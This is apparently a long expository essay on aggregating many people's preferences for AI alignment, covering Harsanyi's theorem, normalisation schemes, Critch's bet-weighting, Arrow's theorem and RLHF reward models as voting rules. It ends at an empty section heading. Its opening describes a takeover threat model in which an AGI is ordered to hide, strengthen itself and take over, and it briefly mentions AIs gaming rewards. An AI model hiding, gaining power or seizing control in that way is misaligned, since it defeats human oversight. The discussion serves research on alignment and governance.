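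Herd argues that without such an agreement, if several groups have AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves, each group has to worry that another will tell its AGI to hide, grow stronger and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played once by many players, in which everyone would be safer if all held back, but the first to attack probably wins. Decent people will hesitate to order an attack, so Herd thinks the winner is likely to be somebody ruthless. A commenter objects that if striking first really works, a well-meaning group could use the same advantage to stop the spread of AGI. Herd agrees that the abilities are the same but doubts that such a group would use them soon enough.

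He ends up hoping that the first people to control an AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on further development and promise to share the AGI's benefits broadly, so that other governments accept the moratorium. They would then use their obedient AGI to work out how to align a sovereign one with human values. This plan is meant to postpone the many-person problem, but its first step requires outsiders to believe a promise about who gets what.

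Talking openly about the question carries some of the risk that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because people who see a published target that slights their values may try to build their own AI first. But discussing guarantees that nobody will be shut out seems less provocative than discussing whose values should win, and it addresses the fear that drives people to race.

Countries could sign a deal to slow the development of superintelligence without agreeing on what it should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen called for such a deal between all the major world powers in July 2026. They want development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, and they think the delay would make problems such as concentrated power easier to handle. The countries would still have to trust one another not to use the delay to get ahead.

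### Alignment as a job for institutions

Even a fair target, agreed on early, might not be enough. LaCroix argues that alignment needs continuing governance and that engineering alone cannot complete it. In predictive policing, for example, a police force wants to reduce crime, but its software learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where officers have patrolled. The software sends more officers to the same districts, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the forecast. Residents of those districts suffer the harm and have the least opportunity to correct the system.

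LaCroix would use different institutions for different parts of this failure. Regulators and liability law can limit the goals that companies pursue. Audits and compulsory incident reports can show outsiders what a system is doing, and public consultation can give the people affected by the system some authority over it. Agreeing on a fair procedure would settle some of the conflict over authority, but the software could still use arrests as a poor measure of crime, and residents might still be unable to check whether it does.

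LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as AI becomes more general and reaches more people. AlphaFold had the well-defined task of predicting the shapes of proteins, and few people made competing demands on it, whereas a general-purpose assistant has a vague task and faces demands from whole societies.

Researchers who want to solve the one-person problem first can accept this account of policing software and still object that institutions need something they can control. A regulator may order a company to change an AI's goal, but the company can't comply if it doesn't know how. LaCroix assumes that an AI's "values" are objectives that people program into it, and Soares doubts that this will hold for more capable systems. Yudkowsky asks only that somebody survive, so LaCroix's claim that perfect alignment is impossible also does little to rebut him.

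The governance argument is strongest for the AI that companies sell now, since developers have a fair amount of control over it and the people it affects have very little. It also gives a practical reason to start early, because legislatures and regulators usually take years to make rules whose effects a developer can undo by releasing a new model.

### Where the two camps part

Neither camp wants to launch a sovereign superintelligence soon. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves CEV for people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI with complicated targets, and Cederborg doesn't recommend launching anything. The camps' disagreement about timing concerns the interval between the first AI strong enough to hold off its rivals and the first decision that nobody can undo. People who would postpone the question expect that interval to be long and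 whoever is in charge to use it well. Their opponents think it might last only until the next election, or that the AI's owners might keep control and never reopen the question.

The camps also fear different irreversible mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear building a superintelligence that nobody can steer. The other camp thinks an AI that works as intended could also do permanent damage, by entrenching its owner's power or enforcing a bad idea of the common good. That danger matters little to someone who thinks nobody will ever learn to steer a superintelligence.

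The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether the work can go ahead in parallel. Cederborg wants some people to analyse alignment targets and doesn't ask everyone else to stop their own work. Herd, who expects the first AGIs to follow instructions, commented under Juggins's post that work on alignment targets had fallen out of favour but was still important. One researcher can look for flaws in a voting rule while another studies why AIs game their rewards, and a technical paper on voting rules is unlikely to start an arms race. Competition for political attention is harder to avoid. A government willing to negotiate one treaty on superintelligence has to decide whether to begin with stopping its development or with sharing the benefits.

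## Adding up everyone's utility

If an AI could learn one person's utility function, it could do the same for everyone else and add up the results. The forum participant who thought the many-person problem was more or less solved had this in mind, and relied on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Researchers still use the theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) scores an AI by a weighted sum of the utilities of everyone it affects. It takes the weights as given and cites Harsanyi to justify considering only sums of this form.

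The theorem is surprising because none of its assumptions mentions adding anything.

### What Harsanyi assumed and proved

Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility. This is equivalent to assuming four things about her preferences. She can compare any two gambles. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which of them she prefers. And no outcome is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, decides her choice.

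He also assumed that the group's ranking, which is the one an AI serving the group acts on, meets these four conditions. His last assumption was the *Pareto condition*, applied to gambles as well as certain outcomes. If everyone thinks one gamble is at least as good as another, the group must rank it at least as high, and if someone also thinks it is better, the group must rank it higher.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

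group utility = w₁ × u₁ + w₂ × u₂ + … + wₙ × uₙ,

where u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is a positive number that says how much it counts, and so on for all n people.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a simple proof using fruit and a coin. Suppose Ana and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least. The group wants to score the outcome where Ana gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry. Let the outcome where both get coconuts score 0 and the outcome where both get bananas score 1.

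Now compare two ways of tossing the coin:

- Heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry. Tails gives them both coconuts.
- Heads gives Ana an apple and Ben a coconut. Tails gives Ana a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

Either way Ana has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, so she doesn't mind which toss they use. Ben doesn't mind either, for the same reason, and so by the Pareto condition the group doesn't. Since the group ranks gambles by expected utility,

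½ × G(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½ × G(apple, coconut) + ½ × G(coconut, strawberry),

where G is the group's utility and Ana's fruit comes first. Doubling both sides shows that pleasing both of them is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ana alone plus pleasing Ben alone.

Those two amounts can be written in terms of Ana's and Ben's own utilities. Suppose Ana is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, so an apple is worth 0.6 to her. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ana has a stake, so the group must be indifferent too. G(apple, coconut) is therefore 0.6 × G(banana, coconut). G(banana, coconut) is Ana's weight, the value the group puts on giving her the best fruit while Ben gets the worst. The same reasoning gives Ben a weight, and the group's utility is the weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's.

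This proof assumes that any fruit for Ana can go with any fruit for Ben. Harsanyi relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Later proofs omit this assumption, but their algebra is harder and the weights may not be unique.

Option P gave Ana, Ben and Chloe utilities of 10, 10 and 0, Q gave them 6, 6 and 8, and R gave them 0, 0 and 30. The theorem implies that no set of positive weights makes Q the winner. Suppose the AI drew lots, with a 70% chance of P and a 30% chance of R. Ana and Ben would each have an expected utility of 7 and Chloe 9, so all three would prefer the draw to Q, and the group would have to prefer it too. But a draw between P and R can't be better than both of them, so at least one of them must also beat Q.

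Many people would choose Q anyway, because the draw is certain to leave somebody with nothing. Choosing Q requires giving up one of Harsanyi's assumptions, as does using any rule that ranks Q first, including multiplying the utilities.

The assumptions are also false, because people often break the four conditions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group violates the Pareto condition only slightly, its utility is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. This result doesn't help when a person's choices fit no utility function, because the AI then has no utility for that person to include in the sum.

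### The weights decide the winner

The fruit argument doesn't determine the size of Ana's weight. Her weight and Ben's must add up to 1, because two bananas score 1, but the proof works whether hers is 0.5 or 0.99.

Which option wins depends on how we weight Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's utilities. R has the highest total on their original scales, but P does if we divide Chloe's utilities by three to match the others' range.

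| | P | Q | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of the original utilities | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Sum with Chloe rescaled to 0–10 | 20 | 14.7 | 10 |

If one of Chloe's original units counts for k of Ana's or Ben's, R scores 30k and P scores 20, so R wins when k is above two-thirds and P wins when it is below. The AI only needs to know which side of two-thirds k is on, but their choices can't show that.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on most points but accepts the criticism that his theorem supports some weighted sum, while utilitarians want everyone's well-being to count equally. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise notes that such a theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the size of each person's utility unit already means something.

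Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that equal weights can come from a rule of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. Added to Harsanyi's assumptions, this rule puts everyone on one scale. But to use it, the AI has to recognise when Ana and Chloe are equally well off, which is an interpersonal comparison.

So the forum participant was half right. For people who accept the assumptions, Harsanyi reduces finding an aggregation rule to choosing one number per person, but much of what people disagree about remains in the choice of those numbers.

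### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Harsanyi thought such comparisons were difficult but possible. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of someone with a ticket to a Mozart concert who can't go and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. Answering means comparing how much each friend would gain, and this is the comparison that adding utilities requires. It doesn't require knowing which friend is happier overall. (The philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice does need that sort of judgement, because it gives priority to whoever is worst off.)

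Harsanyi's method assumes that differences in people's tastes have causes, such as their genes, education and experience. If psychologists fully understood those causes, they could write a single formula that took anyone's situation and the facts about her and returned her utility. People know very little about this formula and use rough personal estimates of it, so they make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds. Harsanyi argued that their judgements can still be meaningful when they are mistaken.

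Harsanyi allowed that some comparisons between people's utilities might be impossible. If a group of people claim to love an esoteric kind of abstract art, an outsider may be unable to tell whether they greatly enjoy it or are fooling themselves. Harsanyi thought that very few public decisions depended on such cases, but an AI serving a whole population might meet them more often. A dispute over building a hospital on a sacred site looks like one of them. Better psychology would help, but somebody would still have to decide that a stronger reaction means a larger benefit.

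An AI that satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions can't avoid comparing people's utilities. If it chooses R over P, it acts as though k is at least two-thirds, whatever its developers think about comparing minds. Harsanyi saw a parallel with probability, where a person who bets consistently acts as if she had assigned odds to every possibility, even when she has little evidence for those odds.

### Giving everyone the same range

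One way to avoid the psychology is to set each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, and then add. This rule made P win once Chloe's scale matched the others'. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives the rule by adding conditions to Harsanyi's, including that it must not matter who holds which preferences. An important step in the proof uses a list of options in which each is one person's favourite and everyone else's worst. These options differ only in whose favourite they are, so the group must be indifferent between them. Since every scale runs from 0 to 1, the weights must then be equal.

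The result depends heavily on which options are on the list. Peitler and Schlag discuss a choice between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. In one, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. In the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, each child's scale puts the worse outcome for that child at 0 and the better one at 1, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag use the example to argue that currently unavailable options can matter. If a child's scale also includes her own death, one more toy is worth almost nothing on it, and the cure wins.

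But a longer list creates its own problem. Suppose P, Q and R are joined by an option S, which has a utility of −30 for Ana and Ben and 0 for Chloe. S is the worst option for Ana and Ben, and no option is worse for Chloe. Yet adding it stretches Ana's and Ben's scales so far that the gap between P and R shrinks from 1 to 0.25 for each of them. The totals become 2 for P, about 2.07 for Q and 2.5 for R, so R replaces P as the winner. Whoever writes the list could therefore steer the AI by adding options that nobody would choose but that are terrible for selected people.

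Peitler and Schlag's version prevents this by measuring each person's utility against all possible options instead of only the available ones. Someone then has to decide which options count as possible. For a superintelligence, they might include paradises and torments so extreme that almost every ordinary gain looks negligible in comparison.

Equal ranges also erase real differences in how much people care. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or the law can make it charge everyone $30. The single price costs the students $7,500 in total and gains the adults $18,750, so it looks better when measured in money. On scales from 0 to 1, the single price lowers the students from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults from 0.25 to about 0.33, so the separate prices look better if the groups are the same size. Peitler and Schlag see this as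 an advantage, because the adults are unlikely to compensate the students. However, the totals on these scales would be the same even if the students hardly cared about the product.

### Equal variance and the man with one wish

A person's range depends only on her best and worst options, while her *variance*, the average squared distance of her utilities from their mean, depends on all of them. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) gives everyone the same variance. With only P, Q and R to choose from, this method also picks P.

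Cederborg found a flaw that appears when there are a great many options. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he imagines a man who gives one option the highest utility and all the others the lowest.

Suppose there are 10²⁴ options, all counted equally, and the man assigns a utility of 1 to his favourite and 0 to every other option. An AI that can redesign the world, or its own successor, could have this many options because every small variation is a separate one. The mean of his utilities is 10⁻²⁴ and the variance is almost exactly the same, so the standard deviation is about 10⁻¹². Dividing his utilities by the standard deviation increases the gap between his favourite and the rest from 1 to about 10¹², a trillion.

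Ordinary people rate many options close to their best and many close to their worst. Someone who puts half the options at 1 and half at 0 has a variance of ¼ and a standard deviation of ½, so her gap becomes 2. Eight billion people like her have a combined stake of 16 billion. Even if they all put the man's favourite at 0, he outweighs them by about 60 to 1.

Even if the man did not exist, anyone who could convincingly pretend to be like him would gain control of an AI that relied on what people said they wanted. A designer could try to stop him by grouping similar worlds into fewer options, since he would lose if there were fewer than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. The outcome would then depend on how the designer grouped the worlds.

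Equal ranges solve the problem he poses, because they give him a stake of 1 against a possible 8 billion. Cederborg also points out that equal variance doesn't cause this problem in the setting it was mainly meant for, where one person is undecided between several moral theories and is considering a limited number of actions. All these methods assume that the AI knows everyone's utility function, which it can't fully learn from votes or from people's choices between pairs of answers.

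### Whether the sum measures well-being

Even if the weights were settled, the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark would deny that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, which calls for maximizing total well-being. Harsanyi's utilities are derived from how people rank gambles, and his theorem doesn't show that equal increases in utility correspond to equal increases in well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap by supposing that utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is only about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Adding utilities then favours the more equal outcome. This is *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

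The distinction can change what an AI does. Suppose Ana and Ben were more timid, and would accept Q in place of a gamble with a 90% chance of P and a 10% chance of R. Before, they would do so only if the chance of P was at most 60%. Their utility for Q would now be 9 instead of 6. With Chloe on the 0 to 10 scale, the totals would be 20 for P, 20.7 for Q and 10 for R, so the AI would switch from P to Q. Yet Ana and Ben might enjoy Q no more than before, and only dislike gambling more. Harsanyi noted that both Rawls and the economist Kenneth Arrow objected to using such utilities in ethics because they thought attitudes to gambling have no moral significance.

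Sen and Harsanyi argued about this in the 1970s and mostly talked past each other. Harsanyi thought Sen wanted to act on the sum of people's utilities while refusing to call them measures of welfare, and he described this as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves sides with Harsanyi and calls Sen and Weymark's criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks nobody before decision theory had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice another, so there was no precise quantity for Harsanyi to have missed. "Twice the size" is ambiguous in the same way, since a box twice the size of another might have twice the height or twice the volume.

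That is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word. An AI's developers would still have to choose which quantity it adds up, and with the timid Ana and Ben, that choice could determine whether the AI picks P or Q.

### Tossing a coin

A weighted sum has no separate term for fairness. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, argues that designers shouldn't add one, because the theorem's axioms are so basic that they deserve more trust than the intuition that equality needs its own term.

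Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, had already questioned one of those axioms. If two people have an equal claim to something indivisible, a government can give it to one of them outright or toss a coin. If it doesn't matter which of them gets it, a group that ranks gambles by expected utility must be indifferent between these policies, since exactly one person gets it either way. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a chance. After a shipwreck in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, and the judge at his trial likewise held that the victims should have been chosen by lot.

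In 1975 Harsanyi replied that chance already distributes advantages through people's genes and life histories, and he saw no reason why an official draw would be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Another objection is that a government with a reason to toss the coin has the same reason to toss it again after it lands, and so would never finish.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, answer that the first toss changes the situation. Both people have had their chance, so their claims are no longer equal and the government should stick to the result. If accidents of birth have already given people equal chances, another draw may be unnecessary for the same reason. But they don't always do so, and Harsanyi's reply is weak when they don't.

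Epstein and Segal also give formulas that could replace the sum. For two people with expected utilities u and v, one formula is L × (u² + v²) + 2uv, where L is at least 0 and less than 1. If the thing is worth 1 to whoever gets it and L is 0.5, giving it to one of them outright scores 0.5. A fair toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and scores 0.75. As L approaches 1, the formula approaches the square of the sum, and the advantage of tossing disappears. A group that uses such a formula has to take account of the chances people had earlier, or it will want to toss again after the first toss.

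### When people disagree about the facts

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. People who want different things often disagree about that too, and then Harsanyi's assumptions can contradict one another.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot is about to divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. They consider a bet in which Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and 20 from splitting the cake, so both prefer the bet.

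Suppose the robot weighs Alice and Bob equally and uses its own estimate of the chance of red. Whatever that estimate is, the bet has a total utility of 30 and sharing has 40, so the robot will share the cake even though both owners would rather bet.

Economists have shown that this conflict is general. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that a group can't, in general, combine its members' probabilities and utilities separately and still respect their unanimous choices, unless one member dictates. Philippe Mongin's results from the 1990s, which Peitler and Schlag summarise, show that a group whose members have different beliefs can't in general satisfy the Pareto condition and also maximise expected utility using probabilities of its own. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), a group whose members agree on the odds can respect unanimity both before and after it learns what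 happened, but a group whose members disagree may have to choose between the two.

Critch keeps the Pareto condition but lets the weights change. He looks for *Pareto-optimal* policies, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, with each person's prospects judged by that person's own beliefs. He proves that such a policy must multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she counts nine times as much as he does and gets the whole cake. After three independent observations like this one, she would count 729 times as much. Harsanyi's fixed sum is the special case in which everyone has the same beliefs, so their relative weights never change.

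In effect, the AI settles bets between the people it serves. They all like the arrangement at first because each expects to win. It looks less attractive later, when people who were wrong about the facts have lost most of their say over what the AI values. Over a long enough period, a community with mistaken beliefs about economics or medicine could end up with almost no influence. Critch assumes that everyone knows what everyone else believes and still disagrees. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic when one side has seen evidence that the other hasn't.

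The alternative is to relax the Pareto condition. Greaves mentions the argument that people have authority over their own tastes but their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. An AI could then use the best evidence about the facts and keep the weights fixed, even if Alice and Bob would both rather bet. This seems the better rule for a public institution, since people don't lose influence for being wrong. Critch, however, is concerned with countries that might build competing AIs if either finds a shared one unattractive, and each will judge it by its own beliefs.

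His theorem doesn't specify what weights they should start with. A policy that serves Alice alone is also Pareto-optimal, and Bob would have no reason to accept it.

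## Voting, and how current AI training already combines preferences

Giving everyone one vote is a simple way to set the starting weights that Critch's theorem leaves open. Voters only have to say which option they prefer, so nobody has to judge whether Chloe's gain is bigger than Ana's loss, which is the hardest part of adding up utilities. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how individual preferences can combine into collective decisions, and much of it compares voting rules.

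Fitting one reward model to many raters' choices works like an election, though AI companies seldom describe it that way. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise, as if they were all looking for the same best answer and sometimes missed it. That makes sense for a translation or a sum, but less sense for a question about abortion, where careful raters would still disagree and the training would have to favour some of them.

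### What no voting rule can do

Suppose Ana ranks the options P, Q, R, as before, but Ben now ranks them Q, R, P and Chloe ranks them R, P, Q. Ana and Chloe prefer P to Q, Ana and Ben prefer Q to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer R to P. Whichever option the AI picks, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied them.

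In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking with no cycles. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders those two, and not on where they put other options.
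- No one person's strict preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets all three conditions, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Making Ana a dictator produces a ranking but meets only the first two conditions. Most practical voting rules don't meet the second condition.

Arrow's theorem is a limited obstacle for AI. An assistant has to choose an answer, but it doesn't need to rank everything it could have said. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to Harsanyi's weighted sum, which also uses the strength of people's preferences. But the records AI companies collect are mostly choices between two answers, which are close to the rankings Arrow's theorem covers.

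### How a reward model counts votes

In RLHF, developers normally use the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to raters' choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, usually adding a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks answers by *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. A candidate therefore gets one point each time a voter prefers it to another candidate, so choices between pairs are enough to work out the result.

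Borda count and majority voting can pick different winners. Suppose three people rank the answers P, Q, R and two people rank them Q, R, P. P beats both Q and R by three votes to two, so it wins every head-to-head majority vote. Under Borda count, P gets 3 × 2 = 6 points, Q gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and R gets 2, so Q wins.

| | Preferred to P | Preferred to Q | Preferred to R | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
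| P | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| R | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The averages in the last column are the Borda points divided by ten, which is the most points any answer could get.

The proof that a reward model follows these averages is short. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If we nudge one answer's score upwards, the fit improves when the answer has been winning more often than the model predicts, and gets worse when it has been winning less often. At the best fit no nudge helps, so each answer's predicted wins must equal its actual wins overall. For every answer y,

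average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(y) − s(z)))) = average over z of the share of people who prefer y to z,

where s is an answer's score, z runs over all the answers, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side gives the Borda ranking. The left-hand side is higher for an answer with a higher score, because all the answers face the same opponents. So one answer scores higher than another exactly when it has more Borda points. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

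For the five people above, the best fit puts Q about 0.31 above P and P about 1.24 above R. The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer Q to P, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer Q to R, when everyone does. The fit only has to match Q's average, where these two errors cancel.

This result holds in an idealised case with unlimited data, where all pairs are equally common and the model can give each answer any score. In that case, Borda count is a defensible rule. Two of the five people put P last and nobody puts Q last, and many people would call Q the fairer choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability, and mention the standard complaint that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

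A company could get the opposite result without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, a different voting rule called Copeland's. P wins two contests and Q wins one, so P comes first.

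The last stage of training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the model gives each answer. In the idealised case, it multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(k × score), where k is larger if the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If P and Q start out equally likely and k is 1, the trained model gives Q about 1.4 times as often as P. If k is 10, it gives Q about 21 times as often, although three of the five people prefer P.

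### Copies of an answer

Borda count depends on which answers are in the running. Suppose the language model also writes P′, a paraphrase of P that all five people like very slightly less. With four options, first place is worth 3 points, and the totals are 11 for P, 9 for Q, 6 for P′ and 4 for R. P has overtaken Q, although nobody has changed their mind about either. (If people chose between paraphrases at random, it would take three copies of P to do this.)

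Language models paraphrase themselves all the time, whereas entering a near-copy of a candidate in an ordinary election takes some effort. Developers largely determine how many versions of each answer reach the raters by how they sample and filter answers. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that near-copies can substantially change the scores that standard reward learning gives to other answers. They propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the set, so that a group of paraphrases together has roughly the influence of one answer. In a small test with language models in place of human raters, adding near-copies changed the usual scores much more than the weighted ones.

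The fix requires developers to choose a measure of how similar two answers are. A measure based mostly on wording could treat "you should take this medicine" and "you should not take this medicine" as nearly identical.

### Overruling everyone

A reward model that can score each answer independently will never rank an answer below one that everybody likes less. Real reward models have less freedom because they also have to score answers that nobody has rated. They compute each score from features of the answer, so a change that improves the fit for one answer also changes the scores of others.

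Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds them up. They proved that a model of this kind can rank two answers in the opposite order from every single rater. A simplified version of their proof starts with three answers that differ in detail and warmth:

| | Detail | Warmth |
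|---|---:|---:|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 60% of people like detail and like warmth twice as much, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% dislike detail, don't care about warmth, and rank them C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits people 60 to 40, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A has one more unit of detail than B and is otherwise the same, so the weight on detail equals the gap between their scores, about 0.27. B also has one more unit of detail than C, which accounts for the whole gap between those two scores, so the weight on warmth is 0.

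Now suppose each answer has a near-copy with slightly less detail, and C's near-copy is also warmer by the same small amount. Everyone prefers C's near-copy to C, the 60% because it is warmer and the 40% because it is less detailed. But the near-copies are so similar to the originals that they hardly affect the fit. The model still gives higher scores for detail and no weight to warmth, so it scores C's near-copy below C.

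Ge and colleagues showed that any rule for these simple models that uses only the winner of each majority contest will also sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. They designed a rule that avoids this by first fixing the order of all unanimous pairs, then filling in the rest of the ranking by how many majority contests each answer wins.

More recent work tries to repair the usual method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that reverses unanimous preferences less often than the standard fit does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that better comparison data can remove the reversals altogether. However, the proof for the simple models requires the pairs of answers to differ by the same amount and equally often in every direction, which is unlikely with real answers.

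Raters rarely all agree, so outright reversals of this kind may also be rare. Ge and colleagues' result is still uncomfortable for developers, because these models fail a test that every standard voting rule for ordinary elections passes.

### What the choices don't reveal

A vote for A over B doesn't show how much the voter cares. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose more consistently when they prefer one answer more strongly. If one person compared A and B many times, we could therefore estimate the strength of her preference from how often she picked A. We can't do the same by pooling one choice each from many people.

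Suppose one person in four prefers answer A to answer B by 4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and everyone else prefers B by about 0.67 points. The first group picks A 98% of the time and the others pick it 34% of the time, so each answer wins half the comparisons. A is half a point better on average, but the data would look the same if everyone were indifferent, or if the preferences were reversed, making B half a point better on average. Procaccia and colleagues proved that even with only two raters, two answers and unlimited data, no method can recover the average scores for every possible pair of raters, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

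Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of who might lose from this. A company trains an assistant to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is a small convenience for most students but a serious loss for those who can't afford college without it.

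Collecting a little more information from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

These methods still rely on interpersonal comparisons. They infer the strength of someone's preference from how consistently she chooses, so a careless rater who loves A can look the same as a careful one who only slightly prefers it. Treating the two raters alike is a decision about how much each person's preferences should count, and nothing in the data can justify it.

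### How much welfare a rule can lose

No rule can always find the answer with the highest average utility, so researchers study how far short a rule can fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average utility, while a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people could have been twice as well off on average.

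They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in utility multiplied by a number η. When η is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. A larger η makes the problem worse, because a strong preference and a weak one then produce the same vote.

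For reward learning with no penalty for drifting, the distortion lies between about η and a multiple of η² when η is large. If each person supplies only one comparison, no rule at all can guarantee a distortion lower than

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Someone who would pick her worst answer over her best 1% of the time has an η of about 4.6. The lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee is then about 2.34, and for reward learning Gölz and colleagues can guarantee only the square of that, about 5.5.

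The proof uses an example with one very good answer among mediocre ones. Suppose about 2.3% of people get a utility of 1 from this special answer and 0 from all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. With η at 4.6, the two groups' preferences balance, so every pair of answers splits the population evenly. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.023, more than twice that of any other, but nothing in the data distinguishes it. If there are many answers, a rule has almost no chance of picking it.

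Reward learning can do far worse once developers add the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. A reward model that can't fit every comparison will fit the common ones best. The language model then has to choose among answers with less reliable scores if the penalty stops it from giving the answers that appeared in most of the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues constructed such cases where the distortion grows exponentially with η. They don't know whether it can grow that fast in the more natural set-up where the answers that raters compare come from the reference model.

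The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between two anonymous answers. Gölz and colleagues show that the top model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, especially because the site compares new and highly ranked models more often than others.

All of these figures are for the worst case, and the populations that produce it are contrived. A developer can't rule out results this bad, but a typical assistant may be much closer to the best possible one.

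### Choosing by lottery

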